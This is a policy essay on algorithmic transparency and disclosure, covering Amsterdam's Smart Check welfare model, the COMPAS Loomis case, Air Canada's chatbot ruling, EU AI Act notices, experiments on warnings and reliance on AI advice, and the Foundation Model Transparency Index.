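The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it measured fairness by the number of applicants wrongly flagged. The model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality by that measure, but unfair to Dutch applicants when judged by the share of flags that were wrong. Narrowing one of these gaps tends to widen another if one group's applications actually need investigating more often.

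To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases where a person with a non-Western nationality had made serious errors counted for less, and cases where such a person had done nothing wrong counted for more. For Western nationalities, the city did the reverse. This almost eliminated the difference between the nationality groups in wrongly flagged applicants. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents, which the city had not looked for.

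Tests on past applications also suggested that Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. When the city used it on nearly 1,600 real applications from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.

| Who selected the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
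| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| Smart Check, first version | Not Dutch | Men |
| Smart Check, corrected, on past applications | Almost equal | Men |
| Smart Check, corrected, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The pilot also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The number of investigations probably rose because the cutoff of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher cutoff would have prevented the increase, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

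Nobody could have foreseen these results just by reading the model, however clear it was, because error rates depend on who applies as well as on how the model calculates the score. The city had to measure them on new applicants. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city put the cost at about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

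### When disclosure helps people cheat

Amsterdam revealed its inputs and the Dutch state hid SyRI's, so they evidently disagreed about how much a cheat could learn from them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The system relies on stand-ins for what the authority really wants to know, and they are imperfect enough to leave room for manipulation.
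2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change to get a better result.
3. The change is worth what it costs them.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

Age does not meet the second condition, because people cannot change their age to lower their score. If Rotterdam had announced that young people scored higher, it would only have exposed itself to criticism.

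People can change their postcode, but few would move house to lower a risk score, so postcode usually fails the third condition. Pretending to live at a friend's address is much easier. That would be gaming, though it also creates a false record that officials can check.

Missed appointments are the hardest of these cases. Rotterdam's model had dozens of inputs about appointments and other contacts with the welfare office. Suppose one of them counted missed appointments and the city published this. A man with an undeclared job could lower his score by attending every appointment while still hiding his wages, which meets all four conditions. A woman who had missed two appointments because she was ill could make sure the office recorded the reason, and so avoid a pointless investigation. Cofone and Strandburg count her response as a benefit of disclosure because it corrects an error. If the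 law requires recipients to attend, the office also gets better attendance from both.

A model with many inputs is harder to game, because people can't easily tell which combination of changes would help. In Rotterdam's model, the same change could affect two people's scores differently. But that complexity also makes it hard for an honest person to see what went wrong.

The state's argument for keeping SyRI secret was somewhat persuasive for individual indicators. Parliamentary documents gave a few examples, such as a person who rents several lock-up garages and registers many vehicles in a short time. Someone running an undeclared car business could read this and register the vehicles in a relative's name. But the state also withheld how inspectors had validated the model, which would not have helped that person avoid detection.

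### The case for secret indicators

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing an indicator can leave honest people worse off. Suppose a welfare office looks for undeclared wages by flagging anyone who deposits more than 900 euros in cash in a month. Of 1,000 recipients, 30 are hiding wages. The rule flags 20 of them and 40 honest people who had, for example, sold some furniture, so one investigation in three finds undeclared wages.

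Then the office publishes the limit, and 15 of the 20 people committing fraud start making smaller deposits. The honest people have no reason to change their deposits, so the rule still flags all 40 of them. The office now has to investigate 45 people to find 5 who are committing fraud, or one in nine. It has to accept that rate, drop the rule, or replace it with something more intrusive, such as home visits.

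All four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions hold here, so the office is right to keep the limit secret while it uses the rule. It could instead choose people to investigate at random, as Rotterdam did for some of its checks, and publish everything, because nobody can game random selection. But only 3 in every 100 random investigations would find someone hiding wages.

This argument justifies keeping the rule secret, but not the figures on how well it works. Nobody could use the numbers 20, 30 and 40 to avoid detection, and the public needs them to judge whether the rule is worth having.

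### Error rates as a reason to ask for more

An authority may also claim a risk of gaming because it has something to hide. Cofone and Strandburg analyse this as a principal-agent problem, in which the authority (the agent) acts on behalf of the public (the principal) but has different interests and knows more about what it is doing.

The authority's interests can diverge from the public's when it designs the model, because it may prefer a cheap indicator even if the mistakes harm other people. They can also diverge over disclosure, which may embarrass the authority but mostly benefits the public. Cofone and Strandburg add that officials tend to work hardest on the errors for which people will blame them. Newspapers may report that a welfare office missed a fraudster, but they usually don't report that it investigated a family needlessly. In the childcare benefits case, the tax authorities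 had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself. Amnesty International concludes that this gave them a reason to seize money whether or not the accusations were correct.

Outsiders can't see motives, so Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at the error profile, meaning how often a system is wrong in each direction and for each group. They would make this disclosure mandatory for systems in which society has a significant interest, because it helps neither cheats nor competitors. If the errors fall mainly on one group or in one direction, the authority should have to disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. An overall error rate isn't enough, since in their example a system that is wrong 10% of the time is 97% accurate for one group and 65% for another.

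Suppose 200 of the 970 honest recipients in the cash example belong to a migrant group, and 30 of the 40 people wrongly flagged come from it. The rule then flags 15% of honest recipients in that group and 1.3% of the other honest recipients. The office might be able to justify the difference, or it might discover that banks often refuse accounts to members of the group, so they handle more cash. Either way, it would have to show someone the rule and defend it.

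On this test, Smart Check's first results would clearly have justified further questions. SyRI's error profile remained unknown. Rotterdam gave journalists the model and the code but not the model's error rates by group, which Cofone and Strandburg would have wanted first. Privacy was a weak reason to withhold those rates, since Amsterdam later supplied aggregate figures of this kind without identifying anyone.

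The proposal is hard to carry out for two reasons. An authority rarely learns whether the people it didn't investigate had committed fraud, so it can't count the cases it missed. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, and a random sample would work best. In Amsterdam, staff could also reasonably disagree about what made an application worth investigating.

The other difficulty is the choice of measure. Smart Check's first version disadvantaged either Dutch applicants or everyone else, depending on which measure in the table is used. An authority that picks its own measure could choose one that shows no problem, much as a lender can choose the baseline for an explanation. Someone else should set the measure in advance, or the authority should have to publish all of them. Cofone and Strandburg treat a bad error profile as a reason to ask questions, not as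 proof of discrimination, so even a rough profile can be useful.

### Tiered disclosure for a welfare model

Cofone and Strandburg think that whether to disclose a system is the wrong question, and that it is better to ask what to disclose, to whom and when. For the welfare office with the cash rule, tiered disclosure could look like this:

| Who receives it | What they receive | What they can do with it |
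|---|---|---|
| The public and elected politicians | The purpose, the kinds of data, the error rates by group, the cost, and who approved the system | Decide whether the office should use it at all |
| A person under investigation | The fact that a system selected her, and the data about her that it used | Correct mistakes and give her side |
| A person whose benefit the office cuts | All the evidence for the cut | Appeal |
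| Independent auditors and researchers | The model, and a way to test it on real records | Check the published error rates and look for bias that the office missed |
| Courts and the data protection authority | Everything, including the 900-euro limit | Order changes or stop the system |

The cash limit only explains why officials selected a claimant and looked at her account. If they then cut her benefit, they have to base that decision on what they found there, such as wages from an employer, and the risk of gaming is no reason to hide those findings from her. In the childcare benefits scandal, officials often refused to tell parents even which information they thought was false or which document was missing.

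Amsterdam's cooperation with the journalists shows how the tier for researchers can work. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports thinks this could become a template for other public bodies. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, which could have sent invented numbers, but they saw no sign that it had. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

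Information disclosed to one tier can reach another. People on welfare are also members of the public, and a person who learns what data the office used about her can tell others. Secrecy could at least be temporary. Once the office abandons the cash rule, it has little reason to keep the limit secret, and publishing it would let people judge past decisions. Trade secrecy would seldom justify withholding more here, since Cofone and Strandburg see no case for it when a government designs its own system with public money.

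The arrangement also depends on the reviewers. Showing everything to SyRI's steering group would not have protected anyone, because the group's advice was not binding.

### Whether to score people at all

City staff first presented Smart Check in autumn 2021 to Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose 15 members were benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The Council's criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age.

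In March 2022, two months before the city ran the first bias test, the Council nevertheless asked the city to stop. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The members objected to scoring welfare applicants for suspicion at all, so a clearer or fairer model would not have resolved their objection.

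Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. He thought the city would have trouble detecting such cases. He also doubted that a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

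Smart Check was looking for serious errors as well as fraud, so the 3% understates what it might have found. Without a model, caseworkers decide whom to investigate. More than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, and according to the city's figures, caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Amsterdam went back to this process when it dropped Smart Check, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the Council had always said so.

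The city has more options than a model or a caseworker, and explaining Smart Check's 15 inputs would not help anyone choose among them. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone equally but was intrusive. It could also check people at random. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The researcher Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it might be better to prevent fraud.

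In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that the usual kinds of explanation leave out this political choice. An applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the model would not have flagged her if she had fewer addresses on file. She could act on that, but she would be following the state's instructions without knowing whether they made sense. Publishing the model's details mostly helps experts. Pamuk would instead require a government to justify the whole system, including who benefits and who bears the burden, in terms citizens can understand and by standards they have settled politically.

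The experts' access was still useful in Amsterdam. Groot Wassink told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that "showed the algorithm contained enormous bias", and that some parties would rightly have objected. His worry was realistic, because the city had measured the bias and had already opened the project to reporters. He stopped this particular model because of its results, so a model that passed its tests would have answered his objection, but not that of the Participation Council, which had rejected scoring applicants at all.

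Elected councillors were in the best position to settle that disagreement, but they learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them. By then staff had worked on the model for about four years. The councillors could have debated in 2019 whether the city should score applicants, since that question did not depend on how the model worked.

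## Warnings and notices given to users

A judge who receives a risk score, or a customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a fare, usually gets a warning that the system can be wrong or a notice that it is AI. Unlike Amsterdam's councillors, who could have stopped Smart Check if someone had asked them in time, these users cannot stop the system. The warning or notice may help them decide how far to trust it, but it can also make them responsible for errors that only the developer or deployer could have found.

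### The COMPAS score in Wisconsin

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses criminal records and an interview to predict reoffending. Loomis was rated high risk on all three scales. Northpointe, the developer, treated the calculation as a trade secret.

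The report already included a warning against using the COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He cited the score, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

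In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS score because its calculation was secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him, holding that judges may consider a score if they also give independent reasons for the sentence. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether that person can be supervised safely in the community. Any report that includes a score must list these limits and carry five warnings.

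| Warning | What a sentencing judge could do with it |
|---|---|
| The developer has used trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores | Ask the lawyers, who don't know either |
| The scores use group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals | Look for facts that set this defendant apart, without knowing which of them the score already reflects |
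| Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk | Trust a minority defendant's score less, without knowing how much less |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study of how well it works in Wisconsin | Very little, since a judge can't carry out the study |
| The developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | Ignore the score when setting the length of the sentence |

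A judge can act on the last warning without understanding the software, but acting on the others requires information that nobody in the courtroom had. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought that it only compared men with other men. Neither side could prove its claim. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, but it did not establish how COMPAS used gender.

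Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe submit a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A trial judge with a full caseload is unlikely to understand COMPAS any better.

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, which had chosen COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, could have commissioned the missing study. Northpointe could have shown its method to an independent expert in confidence. The ruling required neither, and left each judge to allow for the secret method and the missing study. If a bad score contributes to an unjust sentence, the file will show that the judge had been warned.

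The court pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed with his score, such as how many times the police had arrested him. He could find an error in his record this way, but not a badly chosen weight in the formula used to calculate the score.

The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help assess whether an offender is safe to supervise in the community, but not to determine whether he goes to prison. For someone in Loomis's position, these are almost the same decision, because a judge who rules out probation sends him to prison.

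The best part of the Loomis ruling is that judges must give independent reasons for a sentence, which an appeal court can review. Even this safeguard was weak in that case. The trial judge later stated that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but people are bad at judging how much a number has influenced them.

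### Testing the Wisconsin warnings

*State v. Loomis* (2017), the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, predicted that the warnings would fail. It noted that they mention "questions" about minority offenders but give no figures. One analysis had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Judges also faced pressure to use such tools, which some states require. The comment favored excluding secret tools, or restricting their use until more studies were available.

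The law professor Christopher Slobogin praised the ruling for discussing the tools' limits in detail, but told ProPublica that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying who went on to reoffend. Plainer language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants that the predictions were not very accurate.

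These were lay people deciding about bail, so the result may not carry over to judges passing sentence. But it fits what psychologists call anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. Someone who knows that a score is doubtful still has to decide what number to use instead. In an online experiment, participants rated the risk of real defendants, 40 in all, after researchers had lowered the COMPAS scores by three points for one group and raised them by three for another. On a ten-point scale, the first group's average rating was 3.88 and the second's was 5.96.

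### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal put the responsibility on the deployer, Air Canada. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because it did not give the reduction after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

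Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's answer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, finding that the chatbot was part of the website.

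On the second argument, Rivers found that Air Canada had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which was right. Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.

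Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that should have cost 979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference of 650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

Moffatt won without an explanation of how the chatbot worked. A screenshot of its answer was enough, even though Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of software it was. Air Canada's contract defence failed because the airline didn't supply the terms it relied on. It also gave no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted the figure Moffatt had heard by phone. In the Wisconsin case, by contrast, the lack of available information about COMPAS disadvantaged the defendant.

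The case did not involve a warning like those on many chatbots today. If the airline had written "This assistant can make mistakes. Check our fare rules" above the conversation, it could have argued that relying on the answer was unreasonable. But Rivers's reasoning suggests that a company offering a chatbot so that customers needn't search its website can't reasonably expect them to search it anyway. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other tribunals, though, and a court might give more weight to a prominent warning.

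### Notices under Article 50 of the AI Act

The EU has made some notices compulsory. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied to developers and deployers since 2 August 2026, as Daws (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*. The main duties are:

| Situation | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| A person interacts directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot | The developer | Design the system so that the person learns that it is AI, unless this is obvious |
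| A system generates audio, images, video or text | The developer | Mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial |
| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric features | The deployer | Tell the people exposed to it that it is operating |
| Someone publishes a deepfake | The deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content |
| Someone publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest | The deployer | Disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

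There are exceptions, including for some law enforcement systems, and lighter rules for deepfakes in art and satire. People must get the information clearly, no later than when they first interact with the system or see the content. Breaches can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The only grace period is for adding machine-readable marks, not for telling people that they are talking to AI. The European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, but negotiators agreed in May 2026 to shorten this to 2 December 2026.

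A notice of this kind would not have helped Moffatt, who does not seem to have mistaken the chatbot for an employee. A customer in the same position needs to know whether the answer is right and whether the airline will honour it. Article 50 covers neither, and it doesn't entitle the customer to speak to a person instead.

The notice can also leave out instructions that shape the answers. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer or deployer that takes precedence over what the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that most companies keep these prompts confidential and that many tell the model not to reveal them. An airline could instruct its chatbot to mention refunds only when a customer asks and still comply with Article 50.

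Companies have reasons for keeping system prompts secret, such as protecting their methods and making safety rules harder to get around. But users may then attribute a company's decisions to the technology. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users, who overwhelmingly wanted to know about system prompts and have meaningful control over them. The sample was small, and people tend to say yes when a survey offers them more information.

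### When the adviser discloses an interest

A notice can also change the behaviour of the party that gives it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by having students estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely and sent them a suggested value.

The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator was accurate and others more when the estimator guessed high. The second group had a conflict of interest, which the researchers disclosed to only some of the estimators. On average, advisers suggested about $16 when their interests matched the estimator's, $20 when their conflict was undisclosed, and $24 when it was disclosed.

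The estimators did discount advice from advisers with a known conflict, but not by enough. The suggestion has gone up by $4, so an estimator who takes an extra $2 off because of the disclosure still guesses $2 higher than she would have without it. In the experiment, disclosure left estimators with less money and advisers with more.

Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and that they may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. A chatbot presumably has no such feelings, but managers at the company behind it might spend less on correcting wrong answers once every page carries a disclaimer. The coin experiment doesn't show that companies do this, but it gives courts a reason not to treat a disclaimer as a substitute for care.

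Disclosure can also put pressure on the recipient. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would have suggested that they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure fell if somebody else made the disclosure, or if people could decide in private or change their minds later. People may feel less of this pressure with software, but a customer dealing with a salesperson who uses AI could still feel it.

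### Explanations and reliance on AI advice

Explanations might protect users better than warnings, because users can judge the reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

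The AI's help improved results on some tasks, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Invented figures show how the effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI system classifies 100 reviews and gets 80 right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the user accepts | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
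| Wrong answers the user accepts | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Reviews the user classifies correctly | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The user now accepts 92 answers instead of 80, but she is no more accurate. If the AI later gets worse, she will notice less often.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a language model's answers. In their experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources let users check an answer against something the model did not write, and even a lay reader can spot an inconsistency that suggests the answer may be wrong.

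Disclaimers can put people off good advice as well as bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 participants to answer logic questions and estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages, and leaving the final answer out of the advice. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

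Labels have the narrower purpose of telling people where something came from. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect. About 95% of the participants who were shown a label believed it, so they had noticed it.

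A label can truthfully tell readers that a machine wrote a text without making the text less persuasive. A good argument is just as good if a machine wrote it, so this is a failure only if Article 50's labels are expected to protect people from persuasion.

Voluntary disclaimers can also disappear. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to under 1% for those from 2025. Some of the old disclaimers may have been unnecessary for the newer models, which had improved, but users had no say in the change.

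### Dependence and steering

Even an accurate and clear explanation can leave someone less free. Pamuk distinguishes a person's power to get what she wants from the power that others have over her, and argues that a counterfactual explanation can increase both. In one of her hypothetical examples, a child protection agency uses a risk model and tells parents that they could keep their child if they gave up alcohol, had mental health treatment or moved home. The parents now know how to change the result, but they have little choice but to obey, whether or not the advice makes sense.

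Whoever chooses the counterfactual gains influence over parents' lives, since the agency could have named a different change that would also have worked. Human officials make similar demands, but Pamuk replies that parents can question a caseworker and plead their case in person, and that an algorithm's demands are less likely to make intuitive sense. This is a stronger reason to keep a person in the process who can change the decision than to withhold counterfactuals, which also give people grounds for contesting a decision, as in the Austrian credit case.

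Fuller disclosure creates a different kind of dependence, on experts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania published much of the data and methods behind a model that helps staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The model's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and one of the outside evaluations the county commissioned found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the model's predictions, which staff had reduced by overruling it. Pamuk objects that the families had to wait for specialists to settle whether the model was biased, and the specialists disagreed.

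People also depend on experts for the safety of medicines and bridges, and keeping the evidence secret would not make them better off. In Allegheny, openness at least allowed researchers with no stake in the model to contradict its designers. Pamuk's objection is strongest where the only people who can interpret a system work for the company that sold it.

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that consumers subject to credit scoring tend to get either a vague statement that a company used AI or formulas they can't connect to their own situation. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction" because the company has complied but the customer can't use the information.

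Wang (2022), in *Transparency as Manipulation?*, argues that disclosure can steer behaviour. If a credit agency publishes a list of what raises a score, people may start to treat the list as a description of responsible behaviour. The agency can present the list as scientific, which discourages people from asking who chose it. Someone might then keep a credit card she doesn't want and feel irresponsible for wanting to cancel it.

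The philosopher Ulrik Franke questioned how much this should worry people, since plenty of useful information also creates norms. Wang replied that society has a moral duty to care about such manipulation. They disagree partly about what counts as manipulation. A lender that publishes "pay on time" because late payment predicts default gives customers a reason they can examine. It comes closer to manipulation if it doesn't care whether the reason is good, as long as customers comply.

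Explaining an AI decision to the person it affects can do harm, most clearly when the decision penalises something people should be free to do. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke visas. Pamuk imagines the department telling a student which phrases led it to revoke her visa. Other students could then protect themselves by avoiding those phrases, so the explanation would make censorship more efficient. The public would learn more from knowing how the department defined support for terrorism and how many students it had wrongly flagged.

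### Notices that do help

Some notices lead to better decisions. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) report an experiment with an American payday lender. Such lenders charge a fee for a short loan, and many customers renew repeatedly. Customers who saw how the fees add up in dollars over time took out about 11% fewer loans in the next four months. The information concerned a decision they would soon face again, and they were free not to borrow.

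AI notices most often fail as a basis for consent because the people who receive them aren't free to refuse the system. A defendant can't choose a judge who hasn't seen his COMPAS risk score. Job candidates in New York can ask for a different selection process, but the employer may refuse. In such cases a notice can still prepare someone to complain or appeal, but reading it shouldn't be treated as agreeing to the system. For a notice to count as offering a choice, the company has to provide an alternative, such as a phone line staffed by a person, that doesn't take much more of the customer's time or money.

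The timing of AI advice also matters. In *To Trust or to Think?*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept AI advice, for example by having them decide before seeing it. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so companies competing for customers may be reluctant to use them.

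A judge could record a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS risk score, and explain any later change. This might not remove the score's influence, but it would make that influence visible to the defendant and an appeal court, which a warning printed with the score cannot do. Customers should be warned before they pay, whereas Air Canada corrected its chatbot's advice to Moffatt only after the flights.

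Finally, someone who can change the system has to be accountable for it. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that having to disclose conflicts of interest led advisers to avoid them when they could, and to give better advice. In the coin experiment, advisers could not avoid the conflict, and disclosure made their advice worse. A disclosure rule therefore works best when it applies to a party that can remove the problem.

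This is also a reason to give regulators more information than users get. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency" towards users and the people a system evaluates. A customer sees only one conversation with the chatbot, but a regulator with a thousand could discover that it regularly misstated the refund policy and order the airline to correct it.

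Public anger can also hold officials accountable if people know who made the decision. In 2020 the UK replaced cancelled school exams with grades from an algorithm, and almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. Pamuk argues that people could trace the results to particular choices because the government had explained its aims, which included preventing grade inflation. Students did not need to understand the calculation to protest, and after the protests the head of the exam regulator and the education department's top civil servant lost their posts.

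An airline could meet all three conditions with a short message at the top of the chat: "This is an automated assistant. You can speak to an employee before you book. If you book because of an answer you get here, we will honour it." Keeping that last promise would cost the airline money each time the chatbot was wrong, so the airline would have a reason to correct the answers.

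## What developers of the largest AI models publish

Airlines and other companies often build their chatbots on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, from another developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. That developer makes the decisions about training data, safety tests and release, and the public learns about them mostly from what the developer chooses to publish.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

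Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have measured this kind of disclosure since 2023. The latest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release; and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

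The questions are fairly narrow, such as what the five largest sources of licensed data are and how much computing power the final training run took. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average after they did.

The team contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote their own reports. The team compiled reports for six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Of the companies that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said it was too busy.

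| Company | Model | Score | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
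| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Researchers |

The companies' average score was 40.69. They disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they earned 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for data on how people use the models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. They did much better on release and on rules for acceptable use, at 69% each.

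Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Publishing risk results can expose a company to lawsuits, whereas good capability results help sell its model. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

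The three top scorers sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. These customers can also buy from someone else, which gives the developer a reason to disclose more. The explanation is incomplete, since the researchers also class Amazon as a business supplier and it scored only 39.

Nearly all the questions are about accountability disclosure. A few are about explanation, such as whether users can see the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. IBM scored 95 because it published a great deal about how it built and released Granite, but a customer couldn't use most of that to find out why Granite gave her a particular reply.

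### How much disclosure declined

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave 14 developers an average score of 58. By December 2025, the average had fallen by 17 points, mostly because of changes in which companies the Index covered.

The nine companies that appeared in both editions averaged 49, down only about 5 or 6 points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down to 41. The five companies that left had scored above average in 2024.

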